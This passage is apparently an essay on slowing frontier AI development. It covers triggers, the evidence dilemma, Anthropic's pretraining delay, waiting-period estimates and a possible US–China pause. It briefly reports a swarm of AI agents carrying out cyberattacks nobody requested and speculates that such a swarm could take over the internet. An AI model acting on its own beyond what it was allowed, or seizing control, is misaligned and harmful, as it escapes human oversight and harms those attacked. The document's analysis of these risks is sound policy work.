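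Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm warns people of a fire and also lets them leave without feeling foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent for AI, since experts would keep disagreeing about the significance of each advance until very late.

The events of 2026 mostly support him. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that development. Amodei also described in his September essay how a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He thought a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over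 the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported a call for a slowdown. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". People who had heard the same warnings drew opposite conclusions. A trigger is an attempt to provide the shared warning signal they lacked, because those who accept it agree beforehand on what it will mean, but it does nothing to persuade a government that never accepted it.

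The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, calls a related problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before the evidence is strong may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a risk that arrives quickly.

The dilemma is much milder for cheap measures. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if AI arrives within three years. It is worth buying if the chance of AI arriving by then is above 5%, so a forecaster who gives 10% and one who gives 70% should both want it. If the safeguard costs $10 million, the chance must be above 50%, and the two forecasters disagree again. Karnofsky thinks that research alone could easily take decades to produce mature risk management, so companies should start with rough commitments and improve them. That is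 good advice for cheap measures such as testing models or writing emergency plans, but a rough version of a long international pause is harder to try out.

### Work that cannot wait for better AI

People can also prepare by working on the problems an intelligence explosion would cause. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of this work can't be left until advanced AI is able to do it. They accept that AI could do many of the tasks much better than people can. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, helps mainly in the years before AI can search far faster.

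Some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and more capable AI would not help if the same group controlled it. AI might also disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to manage the disruption.

Other solutions are available only for a limited time. Countries may find it easier to agree to share the gains from AI while none of them knows who will be ahead, because a country with a decisive lead has much less reason to agree.

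Slow institutions also need attention early. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a requirement to give at least 15 days' notice may have caused the delay. If technology were advancing ten times as fast, it would progress as much during a one-month delay as it does in ten months today. Governments could shorten such procedures now, and remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

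People risk preparing for the wrong thing. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century's main challenges would have missed many of them. This favours preparations that would help with many different problems, such as spreading data centres across several democracies, over detailed plans for one technology.

Early safety research can also lack the right systems to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because trying to learn about dangerous AI from the models of the time would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models far more informative, so an extra year of research is now worth much more.

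### Buying time

Amodei believes that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if developers use the time to make models safer. In September, he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with governments such as China's.

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using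 each new frontier model to make future models more capable, and Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its computer model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

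| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

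These estimates come from the same model, so they are not independent, and an earlier version underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. But the delays are small for a reason that doesn't depend much on the details. While a new AI model waits, researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod". Inserting the control rods in Fermi's pile stopped the reaction from growing, but a waiting period mainly lengthens the generation time, so the process can still grow more slowly. At Gould and Bostock's ratio of about two days gained for each day of waiting, gaining a year would require delaying every model by nearly six months.

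The pretraining delay has benefits that the model leaves out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. But outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for the original date and the new one, and that it alone decides when to resume. The article also acknowledges that the delay appeared in the company's listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

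### The costs of slowing down

A slowdown delays the benefits of AI along with the dangers. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay, and whether the delay was worth it would depend on how much safer it made everyone else. Another objection is that chips could accumulate during a pause, so progress would jump when it ended. That is a better reason to limit computing power during a pause and lift the limits gradually than to never pause.

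Competition is a more immediate obstacle. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay therefore sets Anthropic back significantly, even though by Lifland's figures it gives the world only a few extra days. If one company stops, its rivals can overtake it, and the danger arrives almost as soon as it would have anyway.

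Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, at least if the worry is that China would go on to push the frontier much further. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei wouldn't, his disagreement with those who want a pause is mainly about how dangerous AI is, and much less about China.

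Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from America's short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so he wants an international agreement. The AI Futures Project had published a detailed version, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready.

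Under the plan, America and China would cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research and on ways to detect cheating. Semafor's *View* notes that the economy could keep growing quickly during the pause, because existing AI could support years of innovation if there were enough data centres to run it. This partly answers the objection about lost benefits. But Semafor also compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The responses from Trump and Beijing two months later made that criticism look fair.

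### If take-off lasts months

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. Triggers work especially badly in a short take-off, because people need time to notice that something has happened and respond. METR published its assessment twelve weeks after its work at Anthropic began. If Anthropic then needed four weeks to decide what to do, and the government needed another eight to act, the whole process would take 24 weeks. That would be about 9% of a five-year take-off, but more than two-thirds of an eight-month one.

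Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend tracking several indicators in real time, and they doubt that planners on the shortest timelines can wait for evidence before each decision. Faster monitoring would speed up detection but not the rest of the response. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A trigger is still useful in a short take-off if the response is ready and someone already has the authority to order it. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but cause more false alarms.

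A waiting period doesn't depend on warning, because it applies to every new frontier model whether or not anyone has noticed an acceleration. A delay of two to five months would add substantially to a take-off of eight months. Preparations that are already finished also remain useful at any speed. Software that helps officials assess evidence might be ready within months, but moving chip factories or training a new generation of researchers would take years.

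An agreement between America and China would probably take longer to negotiate than a short take-off would last. Lifland proposes that America pause first and negotiate afterwards, so that the talks can take longer than the take-off would have. If China proved determined to race whatever happened, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down. This plan works much better for a short take-off, but it requires America to stop before it knows whether China will.
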